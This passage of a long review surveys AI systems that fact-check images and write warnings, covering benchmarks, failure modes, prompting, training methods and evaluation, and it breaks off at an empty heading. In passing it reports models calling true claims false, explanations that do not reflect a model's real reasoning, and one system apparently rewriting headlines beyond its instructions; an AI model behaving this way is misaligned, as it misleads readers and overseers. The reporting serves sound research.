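The lowest error, 0.134, is what a system would get if it reversed about one verdict in 30 and got the rest exactly right. Rothermel and colleagues consider 0.1 acceptable. When they sorted the ratings into false, uncertain and true, Claude was right on 89.6% of all claims, including those with video or only text, and Gemini 3 Flash on 90.5%. Plain Claude with a search tool did better than Claude inside DEFAME, so a strong model may no longer benefit from a purpose-built fact-checking system. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did worse on image claims than it would have by answering "can't tell" every time, and searching didn't help it. Newer models than these are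 now available and would probably score better.

The 90% on VeriTaS and the 55% on AVerImaTeC are compatible, because only AVerImaTeC grades the evidence. The true claims in VeriTaS are also slightly artificial. Language models made nearly all of them by correcting false claims, since fact-checkers rarely write about posts that turn out to be true.

Several models called claims false too often. Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of 0.049 on the false or misleading claims and 1.210 on the sound ones.

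Scores on older claims can also be too high because the answers were in the model's training data. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by having models write fact checks from memory and comparing their evidence with that in the published articles. Even for claims published in late 2025, after the training cutoff of every model with a stated cutoff, the models produced much of the published evidence from memory in 17% to 29% of cases. This can happen because many new claims repeat old ones or depend on long-known facts.

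Such claims raised scores by up to 11 points. After He and colleagues removed them, every model scored below 56% on macro-F1, which gives rare verdicts such as "not enough evidence" the same weight as common ones. Benchmarks therefore need fresh claims. XFacta, a set of about 2,400 social media posts that its creators meant to keep current, was last updated in August 2025.

### An agent's night with 82 photographs

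Mike Caulfield, who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, tuned his latest agent on a couple of hundred examples, then ran it overnight in November 2026 on 82 new photographs from X. In *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026), he calls the results "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do".

One image supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified green Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind the boy and found an announcement that the Xbox edition would not reach North American shops until June 2005.

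Another picture showed the wrestler and actor John Cena in a red floral dress. The agent traced it to a 2023 photograph from a film set in Melbourne, in which Cena wears a black T-shirt and a checked miniskirt. A truck's taillight, a white car and the pattern on a wall match in the two pictures. This evidence is more specific than a mismatch because it identifies the original and shows what somebody changed.

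Caulfield's post is a practitioner's account of his own tool. He published a handful of the 82 checks and gives no error count, so the post doesn't provide an accuracy figure. He writes that the output still "requires human validation". The agent couldn't read SynthID watermarks, so he added that check by hand in a few cases.

Many of the 82 checks drew on older fact checks, because the photographs were variations on known fakes. Benchmarks usually block fact-checking websites so that a system can't look up the answer. They therefore barely test how well an agent handles recycled fakes, which Caulfield considers a large part of a fact-checker's work.

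### How verdicts go wrong

**Misleading text can override the picture.** In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested 11 VLMs on 920 questions about pictures, all of which every model had first answered correctly. They sent each model a message arguing for a wrong answer, for example that a bird in flight was sitting. After one message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 10.5% when the message used a pseudo-logical argument, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still averaged 84.6% across all four kinds of message tested.

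These were older models with their step-by-step reasoning turned off, and captions are usually less forceful than those messages. But a caption still gives the model a claim about what the picture shows. The model has made the error if its description of the picture includes details that appear only in the caption. Asking the model to describe the picture before and after it sees the caption would reveal the difference.

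**An accurate news story can still be about the wrong year, city or person.** *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested how such evidence affects six open text models, using 959 multiple-choice questions, such as what a state's minimum wage was on a certain date. Each model answered every question several times, including once with a true statement about the wrong date, place or person and once with a false statement about the right one. Both statements pointed to the same wrong answer. On questions the models had answered correctly unaided, the true statement made them switch to that answer in 29.3% of cases, and the false statement did so in 75.4%.

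Adding the correct evidence reduced the first kind of error to 0.9%, but the false statement still misled the models 21.0% of the time. They were misled 38.1% of the time when the false statement came first and 3.9% when it came second. The experiment used no pictures and fairly small models, so the percentages may not hold for current VLMs.

A system that checks posts will find both kinds of evidence, because a search can return accurate coverage of a similar event as well as copies of the false post. Telling the model to check whether the evidence applies may not be enough. When the researchers asked directly, the models recognised only 62.4% of the inapplicable statements as inapplicable. Even on questions where they recognised this, they chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time when they saw only that statement. This error appears in a finished warning as a source whose date, place or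 people differ from those in the picture, and a program could compare the dates automatically.

Failing to find a picture online is weak evidence of anything, because the photograph may be new, private or cropped beyond recognition, or the search engine may have missed it. The right verdict is then often "not enough evidence", which current systems are bad at giving. On the roughly 21 AVerImaTeC test claims where it was the correct answer, the two best teams scored 0% and 5%. NewsCLIPpings and EviScene don't include that verdict, so a system built for them has to guess when the evidence is insufficient. A reader can suspect a guess when none of the pages a warning cites contains the picture.

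**Detecting synthetic pixels doesn't establish whether a claim is true.** Deepfake detectors look for traces left by image generators and editing tools. They can't detect a false caption on a real photograph, and a synthetic picture can illustrate a real event. In *Fact or Fake?*, Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on two sets of misleading posts. They measured F1, which is high only if a system catches most false posts and raises few false alarms. On the first set, the detectors alone scored between 0.26 and 0.53, while a system that searched for evidence scored about 0.81. Adding the detectors' results to that system's evidence lowered its F1 by 0.04 to 0.08.

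A warning is flawed if it judges a claim only by whether the image is authentic, for example by concluding that a caption must be right because the photograph is authentic. One of Caulfield's checks assesses the image and the claim separately. An image of John F. Kennedy having a back brace fastened contains a SynthID watermark, so someone made or edited it with AI. The check reports this, but also cites a different photograph showing that Kennedy did wear a brace, and adds that the brace's role in his death is disputed.

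## Prompting and training the model to write the explanation

After the search, a system has a verdict and a handful of web pages, which a VLM has to turn into a few sentences for someone who has seen only the post. Developers can shape that text by changing the prompt or training the model. A prompt takes minutes to change and may be enough for a strong current model. Training can teach a smaller model a task it would otherwise fail.

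### A prompt for an old flood photograph

In a made-up example, someone posts a photograph of a flooded street with the caption "Eastbrook high street this morning. Where is the help?" A search finds three pages. Page A, from the local newspaper, has the same photograph and dates it to February 2014. Page B is this morning's flood warning for the river, and page C is about a different Eastbrook. A prompt for this case might have seven parts.

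| Part | Wording | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "You write short notes for people who have just seen this post, which may be accurate or misleading." | Jargon, and a presumption that the post is false |
| Evidence | "Each page has a letter, a publisher, a date and a line on whether it contains the same photograph. Some pages may be irrelevant." | Using page C because it is there |
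| Order | "Describe the picture without using the caption. List the caption's claims about event, place and date, and match each with a page. Then choose a verdict, and write the note last." | Reading the caption's details into the picture |
| Permission to decline | "If the pages don't settle a claim, write 'not enough evidence'." | An invented origin |
| Length | "Use at most 50 words." | Padding, and the errors that come with it |
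| Tone | "State facts about the picture and caption. Don't comment on the person who posted them." | Accusations |
| Citation | "After each fact, give the letter of the page it comes from." | Facts without a source |

The role given to the model should leave the verdict open, because models readily follow hints. In *Seeing Through Deception*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) added a line to their prompt that presented a news item as either reliable or possibly distorted. When the line presented items as reliable, the share of misleading items that GPT-4o caught fell from 71.1% to 29.3%. When it presented them as possibly distorted, Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy on honest items fell from 95.9% to 3.4%. This happened even though the prompts told the models to rely on the visual and textual evidence. The prompt by Delvecchio and colleagues gives an even stronger hint, because it states the verdict before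 asking for reasons.

In the same study, GPT-4o recognised 21.8% of subtly misleading captions when it had only the picture and caption, and 70.2% when it also had a trustworthy article about the event. The smaller GPT-4o-mini recognised 36.8% with the caption and article, but only 18.8% when it also had the picture, probably because the picture seemed to confirm the caption. With a small model, it may be better to compare the caption with the evidence first and add the picture afterwards.

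A prompt published in *FaithRL* (2026) warns the model that the references may not help and lets it answer "I don't know". Allowing that answer may not be enough to get the model to use it when it should. In the AVerImaTeC competition, "not enough evidence" was an allowed verdict, but the two best teams almost never gave it when it was right.

Yan and colleagues use a template that follows the order in which fact-checkers reason. The model analyses the text and describes the picture, then answers questions that depend on the kind of deception, such as whether the picture shows signs of editing.

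The order of points in the finished note also matters. *FaithLens* (2025), which covers models that check claims against documents, criticises a GPT-4o explanation for opening with the correct part of a claim, a definition of animation. A reader might take this to mean that the whole claim was true. The paper prefers an explanation that restates the claim and then cites the document.

Here are two possible notes on the flood photograph, both written for this example and both with the right verdict.

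| Weak note | Good note |
|---|---|
| "WARNING: this image is fake. Eastbrook does lie on a river and has flooded before, but the picture and caption have low semantic consistency. The poster is trying to stir up anger at the emergency services." | "This photograph of Eastbrook high street is from February 2014, not this morning (page A). The river is under a flood warning today (page B), but the pages found don't show whether the street has flooded." |

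The weak note calls an authentic photograph fake, concedes a point before giving any reason, and uses a phrase that few readers will understand. It also includes a guess about motive, but neither the real date nor a source. The good note corrects the date and leaves open whether the street is flooded now, which matters to anyone who lives there. A program can replace the page letters with links.

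### SNIFFER: learning from a stronger model's explanations

Prompting helps little if the model can't do the task. InstructBLIP, an open VLM from 2023, judged only 47.4% of the image-caption pairs in NewsCLIPpings correctly and caught 4.6% of the false ones. In *SNIFFER* (2024), Qi, Yan and colleagues trained InstructBLIP to judge and explain at the same time, and their system judged 88.4% of the pairs correctly.

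NewsCLIPpings contains no explanations, so the researchers had GPT-4 write them. For each false pair, GPT-4 received the caption, the photograph's original caption and InstructBLIP's description of the photograph, but not the photograph. It had to name the most likely mismatch as if it could see the photograph, in a fixed form: the person in the caption is X, and the person in the image is Y.

This produced 35,536 explanations. An equal number of genuine pairs all had the same stock sentence, that the image was rightly used. GPT-4 worked from captions, so it could name someone who was mentioned in the original caption but not shown in the photograph, and SNIFFER could learn to do the same.

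The researchers first trained the model to write captions for about 368,000 news photographs, so that it would write "Donald Trump" where it had previously written "man". They then trained it on explanations written by GPT-4. They adjusted only the component that passes visual information to the language model.

The finished system makes two checks. The internal check compares the picture with the caption, using a Google service that suggests who or what is in the picture. The external check compares the caption with text from pages found by a reverse image search. The language model then uses both results to write a final answer.

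One test caption is about Jeffrey Thompson, who pleaded guilty to funding a shadow campaign for Vincent Gray, but the photograph shows Harry Thomas Jr. instead. InstructBLIP and OpenAI's GPT-4V both correctly ruled out Thompson but misidentified the man as Gray, who is also named in the caption. SNIFFER correctly identified him as Thomas and cited the retrieved pages about him.

Even so, the web pages added little to accuracy overall. With both training stages, SNIFFER reached 83.1%. The names suggested by Google's service raised this to 88.2%, and the pages added only 0.2 points, partly because fewer than 60% of the pairs had any retrieved text. Adding the first training stage to the second raised accuracy by only 0.6 points.

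Qi and colleagues also showed ten people 20 false pairs. Before reading SNIFFER's explanations, the participants judged the pairs genuine 31% of the time, and the explanations reversed 87% of those judgments. But the researchers chose only pairs that SNIFFER had judged correctly, so the test doesn't measure how often people would accept its explanations when it was wrong.

The same four researchers later built TRUST-VL and trained it on examples whose reasoning was written by GPT-4o. Whenever GPT-4o's verdict disagreed with the known answer, they gave it hints based on that answer until it agreed. Some of the training examples therefore justify a verdict that GPT-4o reached only after hints. The researchers accepted 98.5% of the examples they inspected by hand.

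### MIC: rewarding each part of the answer

A reverse image search may find nothing for an AI-generated picture, but a detail in the picture may still contradict the claim. *MIC* (Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to find and explain such details.

The dataset has 8,812 image-claim pairs, built from 4,406 news captions. Each caption appears once with its real photograph and once with a version in which an AI tool changed one detail. The changes fall into nine types: clothing, flags, gestures, signs, architecture, infrastructure, technology, branding and natural environment. GPT-5.5 planned the changes and drafted the explanations. Two people reviewed each of the 1,533 candidates for the test set and discarded 132.

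For one photograph of Broadway in 1951, the tool replaced a pizza sign with a World Cup poster. A correct answer has four parts, which follow a passage of reasoning:

| Part | Answer for the Broadway picture |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Inconsistent |
| Inconsistency type | Branding |
| Visual evidence | A poster for the 2014 World Cup in Brazil |
| World knowledge | A 2014 advertisement can't have been on Broadway in 1951 |

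Zeng and colleagues started with Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. They first used supervised tuning, which trains the model to reproduce reference answers. This teaches the format, but it normally gives every word of an answer equal weight, so it penalizes a wrong verdict little more than an unusual choice of words.

The second stage uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to the same question, and a program scores each one. For an inconsistent picture, the verdict counts for 35% of the score, the inconsistency type for 25%, the visual evidence and the world knowledge for 15% each, and the format for 10%. For a consistent picture, only the verdict and format count. The program scores the visual evidence and world knowledge by how close their meaning is to the reference text, using cosine similarity between vectors.

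GRPO then compares each answer's score with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If four answers scored 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the average would be 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.28. The best answer would have an advantage of 1.4, the worst −1.4 and the other two 0. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the best one and less likely to write ones like the worst. *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?* (2026) also uses GRPO, and says the method's main benefit is that it needs no separate model to criticise the answers.

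Most of the improvement came from supervised tuning, and GRPO added three to six points on each measure. In the table, "familiar" means the inserted items, such as a particular flag, also appeared in the training data, and "new" means they didn't.

| Training | Macro-F1, familiar | Macro-F1, new | Correct type, familiar | Correct type, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 59.4 | 19.1% | 19.6% |
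| Supervised tuning | 90.2 | 86.2 | 86.8% | 74.5% |
| Supervised tuning and GRPO | 94.9 | 90.3 | 89.8% | 78.7% |

GRPO also raised the similarity of the world-knowledge explanations to the reference texts, from 79.0 to 82.5 for familiar items and from 72.7 to 75.8 for new ones.

Zeng and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For familiar items, the resulting model wrote explanations even closer to the references (83.9), but its verdicts got worse, with macro-F1 falling to 75.1.

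In the main test, every inconsistent picture was AI-edited and every consistent one was a real photograph, so a model could score well just by detecting AI edits. To control for this, the researchers made harmless AI edits to 200 pictures, such as adding a yellow taxi in New York, and paired them with AI-generated inconsistent ones. MIC still scored 84.9, which suggests that it relies mostly on the content.

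MIC sometimes gives a false reason for a correct verdict. In a picture of Ramallah, the AI tool had replaced Arabic shop signs with Urdu ones, but MIC called the picture inconsistent because of a Dell computer shop that isn't there. In another picture, it identified Italian rifles as Russian. The scoring may tolerate that kind of error, since two descriptions of rifles have similar vectors even if they name different countries. Of 30 failures the researchers examined, MIC missed the edit in 15, named the wrong country or brand in nine, and cited something absent from the picture or an unedited feature in six.

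*Believing without Seeing* (2025) describes a further check that could catch some of these inventions. It turns an explanation into questions and has a model answer each one from the picture. Asking "Is there a Dell shop?" would probably have exposed the error in the Ramallah explanation.

MIC does no web search, so the only outside information it can use comes from its training data. It looks for details that contradict the caption, and an old photograph of the right street may have none. MIC would therefore probably label the Eastbrook post as consistent.

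### Restoring what a true headline leaves out

Some posts mislead without containing a false statement. For example, a headline and picture might present an immigration operation as a crackdown on criminals, while the article is mostly about harm to ordinary immigrants. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a set of 6,000 news previews, half of them misleading, and a system called OMGuard that detects such omissions and rewrites the headline.

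OMGuard writes down what a reader would conclude from the preview alone and what they would conclude from the whole article. It compares the two, gives a verdict and explains what is missing. It then uses its explanation to revise the headline, adding at most three words.

The success of a rewrite depends heavily on the explanation. When the rewriting model received only the label "misleading", it fixed 17% of the headlines. With reference explanations, even untrained open models fixed most of them. OMGuard succeeded in 75% of cases when given only the preview and article, compared with 27% for Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it is based on, and 56% for a version with 235 billion parameters. These results come from a model that needs instructions for a rewrite, so they don't show that human readers need more than a label.

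In 67% of the misleading previews, the main fault was missing background or conditions, which a few words can often supply. Rewriting succeeded 88% of the time when the fault was in the text, but only 46% of the time when the picture created the false impression. A warning about a post with a misleading picture should describe what the picture leaves out.

The 75% figure makes the length limit look easier to meet than it is. Li and colleagues also tested a stricter setting, where the new headline had to keep the original's style and wording as far as possible. OMGuard succeeded just as often, but its headlines shared much less wording with the originals than the reference corrections did (28.7 against 61.5 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap). Some of its success may come from rewriting more than the instructions allowed.

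### Whether to name a motive

A note could also tell readers why someone made the post. Wu and colleagues, who tested the trusting and suspicious hints, argue that fighting misinformation requires understanding what its creators want. For instance, a reader who knows that a caption is meant to turn people against a government might find it easier to recognise similar captions later.

But VLMs are poor at recognising intent. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o play news creators with assigned goals, such as causing political polarisation, and produce 12,000 image-caption pairs, some misleading and some honest. They then tested 14 VLMs on the pairs, giving them a trustworthy article about each event. Gemini 1.5 Pro caught the most subtly altered captions, 84.7%, but also flagged nearly a quarter of the honest ones. No model caught more than 57% of the subtly altered pictures. When the models had to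 choose the creator's goals from a list, the best F1 scores averaged 75% for altered captions and 55% for altered pictures.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Some of the altered pictures were unclear, and GPT-4o caught more of them when a better image generator made them. Real posts are also harder because nobody has a record of what their creators intended. The person who posted the Eastbrook photograph might be lying, or might have received it from a neighbour and believed it.

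Someone can correct a wrong date in a note from the source, but a note that gives a wrong motive falsely accuses a person, and the pages that a search finds will rarely contain evidence for or against the motive. The safer rule is to describe the impression that the post gives ("the caption makes a 2014 flood look like today's") and to mention a motive only when a reliable source documents it, such as an admission by the creator.

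Intent may still be useful in training. After Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,000 of their examples, its macro-F1 on MMFakeBench, a general misinformation test, rose from 28.0 to 58.7. But the training labels were only "misleading" and "non-misleading", so the experiment doesn't show that writing about motives helps models or readers.

### Why a fluent explanation may not give the real reason

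Researchers call an explanation *plausible* if it satisfies people and *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A VLM generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may not reflect the calculations behind the verdict. Training on explanations written for a known answer, as in SNIFFER and TRUST-VL, rewards plausibility.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) measures how well VLMs' explanations reflect what influenced their answers. The researchers used an AI editor to remove one object from a picture, such as a backpack, and asked eight open VLMs the same question about both versions. A faithful explanation should be more likely to mention the backpack when removing it changed the model's answer a lot than when it changed the answer little.

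The size of the change correlated only weakly with a mention of the object. The correlation averaged 0.30 on one dataset and 0.26 on the other when the models answered first and explained afterwards, and 0.20 and 0.13 when they reasoned before answering. It was higher with explanations written afterwards for every model on both datasets. This is a reason to have the model write the reader's note after the verdict, as the Eastbrook prompt does, even if it has already worked through the evidence. The test used everyday pictures and fairly small models with their built-in reasoning modes switched off, so the correlations may differ for current fact-checking systems.

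Another way to test a system is to change the evidence and keep the claim. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with written claims, a model followed the swapped evidence about 46% of the time and kept the original label about 23% of the time. A developer could run this test on the Eastbrook post by changing the date on page A to this morning. If the system still called the post misleading, its verdict would not depend on the page it cites.

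Other measures with similar names test something different. *MiniVer-V* (2026), a study of short videos, counts a verdict as faithful if the model selected at least one piece of evidence that human annotators considered essential. This measures whether the model agrees with people about which evidence matters, but the model may have relied on something else to reach its verdict. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) examines the model's internals for signs of unfaithful reasoning, but advises treating the results as diagnostic and not as the true explanation.

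An unfaithful explanation can still be useful to readers. If page A does date the photograph to 2014, the note on the Eastbrook post is correct however the model reached its verdict. The note should present evidence that readers can check and avoid phrases like "we flagged this post because", which make unverified claims about the system's reasoning. Developers have more reason to worry, because a convincing explanation can hide a shortcut, such as judging by the tone of the caption, that could fail on other posts.

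## Measuring whether a generated warning is accurate and helpful

An editor can test a warning before publication if it cites evidence. Researchers test generated warnings by comparing them with a reference text, having another model score them, or asking lay readers or professional fact-checkers to rate them. The same warning can score very differently depending on the method.

### Four checks on accuracy

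A warning can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so it helps to check four things separately.

| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Is the post really misleading? |
| Reason | Does the warning identify what makes it misleading? |
| Support | Does the cited page back each statement, including every name, number and date? |
| Origin | Does the warning give the picture's true place, date and event, or admit that they are unknown? |

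Delvecchio and colleagues' system generated a warning that wrongly placed the victims of a child abuse ring in the Second World War. This warning passes the first check but fails the other three.

For example, a post on X used a photograph of a peaceful rally to argue that 6 January 2021, the day a crowd stormed the US Capitol, "wasn't an insurrection". Zhou, Sharma and colleagues (2024) reproduce a two-sentence Community Note about the post in *Customized large language models can outperform Community Notes in correcting misinformation*. According to the note, which links to a BuzzFeed News article, the photograph shows a separate, peaceful rally at the Kansas state house on the same day.

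The verdict is right because a photograph from Kansas is not evidence of what happened in Washington. The reason is also right, since the note identifies that mismatch. To check the support, an editor would open the linked article and see whether it confirms the place, the date, the building and that the rally was peaceful. The link's address includes "topeka-kansas", which is encouraging but shows only that the article is related to the city. If the article confirms the details, the note also passes the origin check.

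MUSE, the system that Zhou and colleagues built, generated a longer warning about the same post. The warning correctly labels the post misleading, but most of the text is an argument that the attack on the Capitol fits the definition of an insurrection. It also attributes five deaths and at least 140 injuries to the violence. An editor would need a source for both numbers, and for the claim that the violence caused the deaths. The warning then contrasts the attack with a peaceful demonstration in Topeka, but doesn't identify the photograph as showing that demonstration. It therefore fails the origin check, even though MUSE had found and linked to the BuzzFeed article.

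An editor should keep the four results separate. Averaging them with scores for grammar and politeness could give a well-written warning a high score even if it has the wrong date.

### Word overlap with a reference text

The cheapest automatic method measures how many words a generated warning shares with one that a person wrote. The most common measures are the ROUGE scores, which *Entailed Opinion Matters* (2025) uses to grade fact-checking explanations. ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with other words in between. One common way to turn these counts into a score is:

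score = 2 × shared items / (items in the warning + items in the reference)

Suppose the reference for the made-up Eastbrook flood photograph is "This photograph of Eastbrook high street is from February 2014, not this morning." Here are the scores for two possible warnings:

| Warning | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This photograph of Eastbrook high street is from February 2019, not this morning." | 92% | 83% | 92% |
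| "The picture is old: it shows the flood of February 2014." | 33% | 9% | 25% |

ROUGE measures word overlap with the reference and gives "2014" no more weight than "of". It therefore scores the first warning, which has the wrong year but shares 12 of its 13 words with the reference, far higher than the second, which is correct but uses different words.

BERTScore, another common measure, compares vectors that represent the words in context, so it handles paraphrases better. It probably does little to catch a wrong year, since "2014" and "2019" appear in similar contexts. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found that both ROUGE and BERTScore correlated very weakly with human judgments of whether a machine-written summary was faithful to its source and whether it was factually correct. An automatic test of entailment (whether one text follows from another)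 did better, correlating moderately with faithfulness (between 0.40 and 0.59) but still weakly with factual correctness.

Low word overlap with a reference text can still show that a generated text is about the wrong subject. *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing* (2021) uses ROUGE, a measure of overlap, for a similarly limited check, to confirm that an explanation keeps the important information after a program rewrites it.

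Breaking a reference into separate points is more informative. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, did this for 222 manipulated videos, each with three to five false points that a system had to find by searching for related footage. Three models voted on whether a system's explanation matched each point. The best system, built on GPT-5.5, found 61.4% of the points, but it found every point in only 43.2% of the videos. It found 98.9% of the points in videos that exaggerated or played down a real event, but 11.1% in videos with a swapped face.

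This method comes close to the "reason" check, but it counts only the reference points a system finds, so it doesn't penalize an explanation for adding an invented accusation. A person must also write the reference points, and nobody will have done that for a post that appeared an hour ago.

### A model as judge

When there is no reference explanation to compare against, researchers often ask a language model to grade the generated one. In *From Manipulation to Mistrust* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o rated explanations of misleading short videos from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness, informativeness and soundness. The paper's system, FakeAgent, beat two larger models on informativeness and soundness. Three human experts also rated explanations for 200 videos, 20 for each of ten kinds of deception. They judged whether each explanation described the video accurately, reasoned correctly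 and reached the right conclusion, and FakeAgent again did best.

The experts' three scores are more useful for finding faults, because they separate a misread picture from a bad inference. Persuasiveness is a doubtful quality to reward, because FakeAgent's verdicts were right only about 68% of the time and a wrong verdict does more harm when its explanation is persuasive.

Plausible explanations easily persuade model judges to accept an answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 models a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, but only 29.7% when the same answers came with a plausible one. They also rejected fewer of the correct answers (12.6%, down from 23.3%). These two changes nearly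 cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points and would barely reveal the problem.

Adding an explanation made judge models accept 36% to 39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect". By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Explanations that used deliberate persuasion techniques, such as threats, were no more persuasive on average than plain ones. Warning the judges to be careful, or having them solve the problem first, gave limited protection that varied by model.

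The questions were about medical images, charts and details that models tend to misread, so the percentages may differ for fact checks. But a generated warning, like the test items, gives an answer with a supporting explanation, so a judge that reads the whole warning could make the same mistake.

Model judges seem more dependable when the question is narrow and the evidence is in front of them. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), several models judged whether a cited source supported each of 102 claims, and they agreed with one human annotator on 80.4% to 90.2% of them, depending on the model. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 87.8% of a smaller set, so the best models matched the annotator about as often as a second person would. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the annotator had accepted, probably because it was stricter about overstatement.

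Agreement was weaker when the question was about overall quality. *Ask or Answer* (2026) compared a model's ratings of 100 replies to health misinformation with the average ratings of three doctoral students. After rounding, the ratings matched 73% of the time. Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.55, compared with 0.63 to 0.78 among the students. The two studies used different material, so their results are only roughly comparable. Still, it seems wiser to give a judge one statement and one page at a time than to ask it to rate the overall quality of a warning.

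### Scoring an explanation against the picture

*Believing without Seeing* describes two automatic scores for explanations that VLMs give when they answer questions about pictures. In one example, a VLM had to tell the time of day from a photograph. The right answer was "afternoon", but the VLM answered "noon", citing a clock on a building and shadows that suggested the sun was at its highest.

The first score, Visual Fidelity, is the share of the explanation's visual details that a second model confirms when it looks at the picture. Here it was 0.50. The second, Contrastiveness, measures how well the explanation rules out other answers. A program estimates how strongly the explanation implies each possible answer, then divides the figure for the chosen answer by the total. The explanation implied "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but also "afternoon" with 0.72 and "morning" with 0.01:

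0.98 / (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01) = 0.57

The explanation scored poorly because it mentioned the clock without giving the time on it. Similarly, a warning that mentions only the water in the street describes the Eastbrook photograph accurately, but that detail doesn't show whether the photograph was taken this morning or in 2014.

The researchers then tested whether the scores help people who can't see the image, such as blind users. Participants read a question, the VLM's answer and its explanation, and judged whether the answer was correct. Each version of the test had 30 participants per dataset. On one of the two datasets, showing people the product of the two scores raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with the explanation alone, and lowered the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. The accuracy figure leaves out anyone who answered "unsure".

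Visual Fidelity depends on models to write and answer the checking questions, and they did both well. Experts judged 95.2% of 210 questions to be properly grounded and 95.0% of the answers to be correct. The final scores were less reliable. After the researchers reduced each score to high or low, they measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which also corrects for chance. It was about 0.5 between Visual Fidelity and each of two experts, and 0.68 between the two experts.

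Visual Fidelity can't confirm that a photograph dates from 2014, because that information isn't in the picture. Readers of a warning can see the picture but usually not the pages the system read, which puts them in a similar position to the participants. A score for how many of a warning's statements those pages confirm might help readers in the same way, but the study didn't test that.

### What experts and lay readers thought of MUSE

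The tests of MUSE provide the most detailed comparison of generated warnings with human ones. The system writes search queries about a post, discards irrelevant pages and ranks the rest by ratings of their publishers' factuality and political bias. GPT-4 then writes a response with links. If the post includes a picture, other programs first describe it, name any public figures and copy any text.

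Zhou and colleagues tested MUSE on 247 posts from X that each already had one highly rated Community Note and one with an average rating. Ten people with fact-checking experience compared the responses without knowing who or what had written them. They scored the responses on 13 criteria, including whether the explanation was correct and whether the links opened, and then gave an overall mark out of 10.

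| Experts' judgment | MUSE | Highly rated notes | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, out of 10 | 8.1 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Found at least one fault in the post and misidentified nothing | 91% | 72% | 80% |
| Found every fault | 61% | 26% | 38% |
| Explanation fully correct | 70% | 55% | 47% |
| Text completely factual | 74% | 59% | 45% |

MUSE did best on every measure, but it was much better at locating a fault than at explaining it without error. About a quarter of its texts contained something false, unverifiable or in need of context. Notes that X users had found only moderately helpful had an average rating of 5.2.

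On posts with pictures, MUSE scored 25% higher than a version without search and 33% higher than a version that couldn't process images. Its warnings were just as good when it could use only pages published before the post. It took about two minutes and cost about 20 cents per post, whereas the highly rated notes typically appeared 13 hours after the post.

The experts often disagreed, especially about facts. Their agreement (κ) was 0.41 to 0.51 for overall quality but only 0.28 to 0.40 for factuality and the accuracy of explanations. The gap between 8.1 and 6.3 is still convincing because it is based on more than 200 posts. One expert's opinion that a single warning is accurate is weaker evidence, so a second expert should review warnings where a mistake would be serious.

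The study hardly tested for false alarms. About 94% of the posts were at least partly misleading and only 3% were fully accurate, so a program that called every post misleading would have got about 94% of the verdicts right. The questionnaire also had no question about whether a response gave the picture's true origin, and failing to give it is the main fault in MUSE's warning about the Kansas rally.

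Lay readers were far less sensitive than the experts to differences in quality. In a separate test, 988 Americans each read one post and one response, and rated the response's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. MUSE averaged 4.9, 8% above the average-rated notes. GPT-4 alone was 6% above them, although the experts had found that 49% of its links led to missing pages. A person who reads one response and has nothing to compare it with probably judges it largely by how it sounds. The 20 people who rated Delvecchio and colleagues' system had the same difficulty.

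People also didn't reliably change their minds when they trusted a response. On another seven-point scale, participants' belief that the post was misleading rose from 4.5 to 4.9 after they read MUSE's response. None of the other responses changed that belief significantly, including the highly rated notes, which people trusted as much as MUSE's response. No response significantly changed people's intention to share the post, but that was low to begin with. Participants answered immediately after reading, so the test didn't measure whether the effect lasted.

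Newer models still need a search tool for their references. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to respond without one, only 70% of its links worked, and 81% of those were relevant. Overall, 43% of its references were unusable, compared with 2% for MUSE. Zhou and colleagues judged relevance by automatically comparing the text with the linked page, so a page about the right flood in the wrong year would probably have passed. These figures therefore measure only whether a link is real and on topic, which is less than the "support" check requires.

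### What professional fact-checkers ask for

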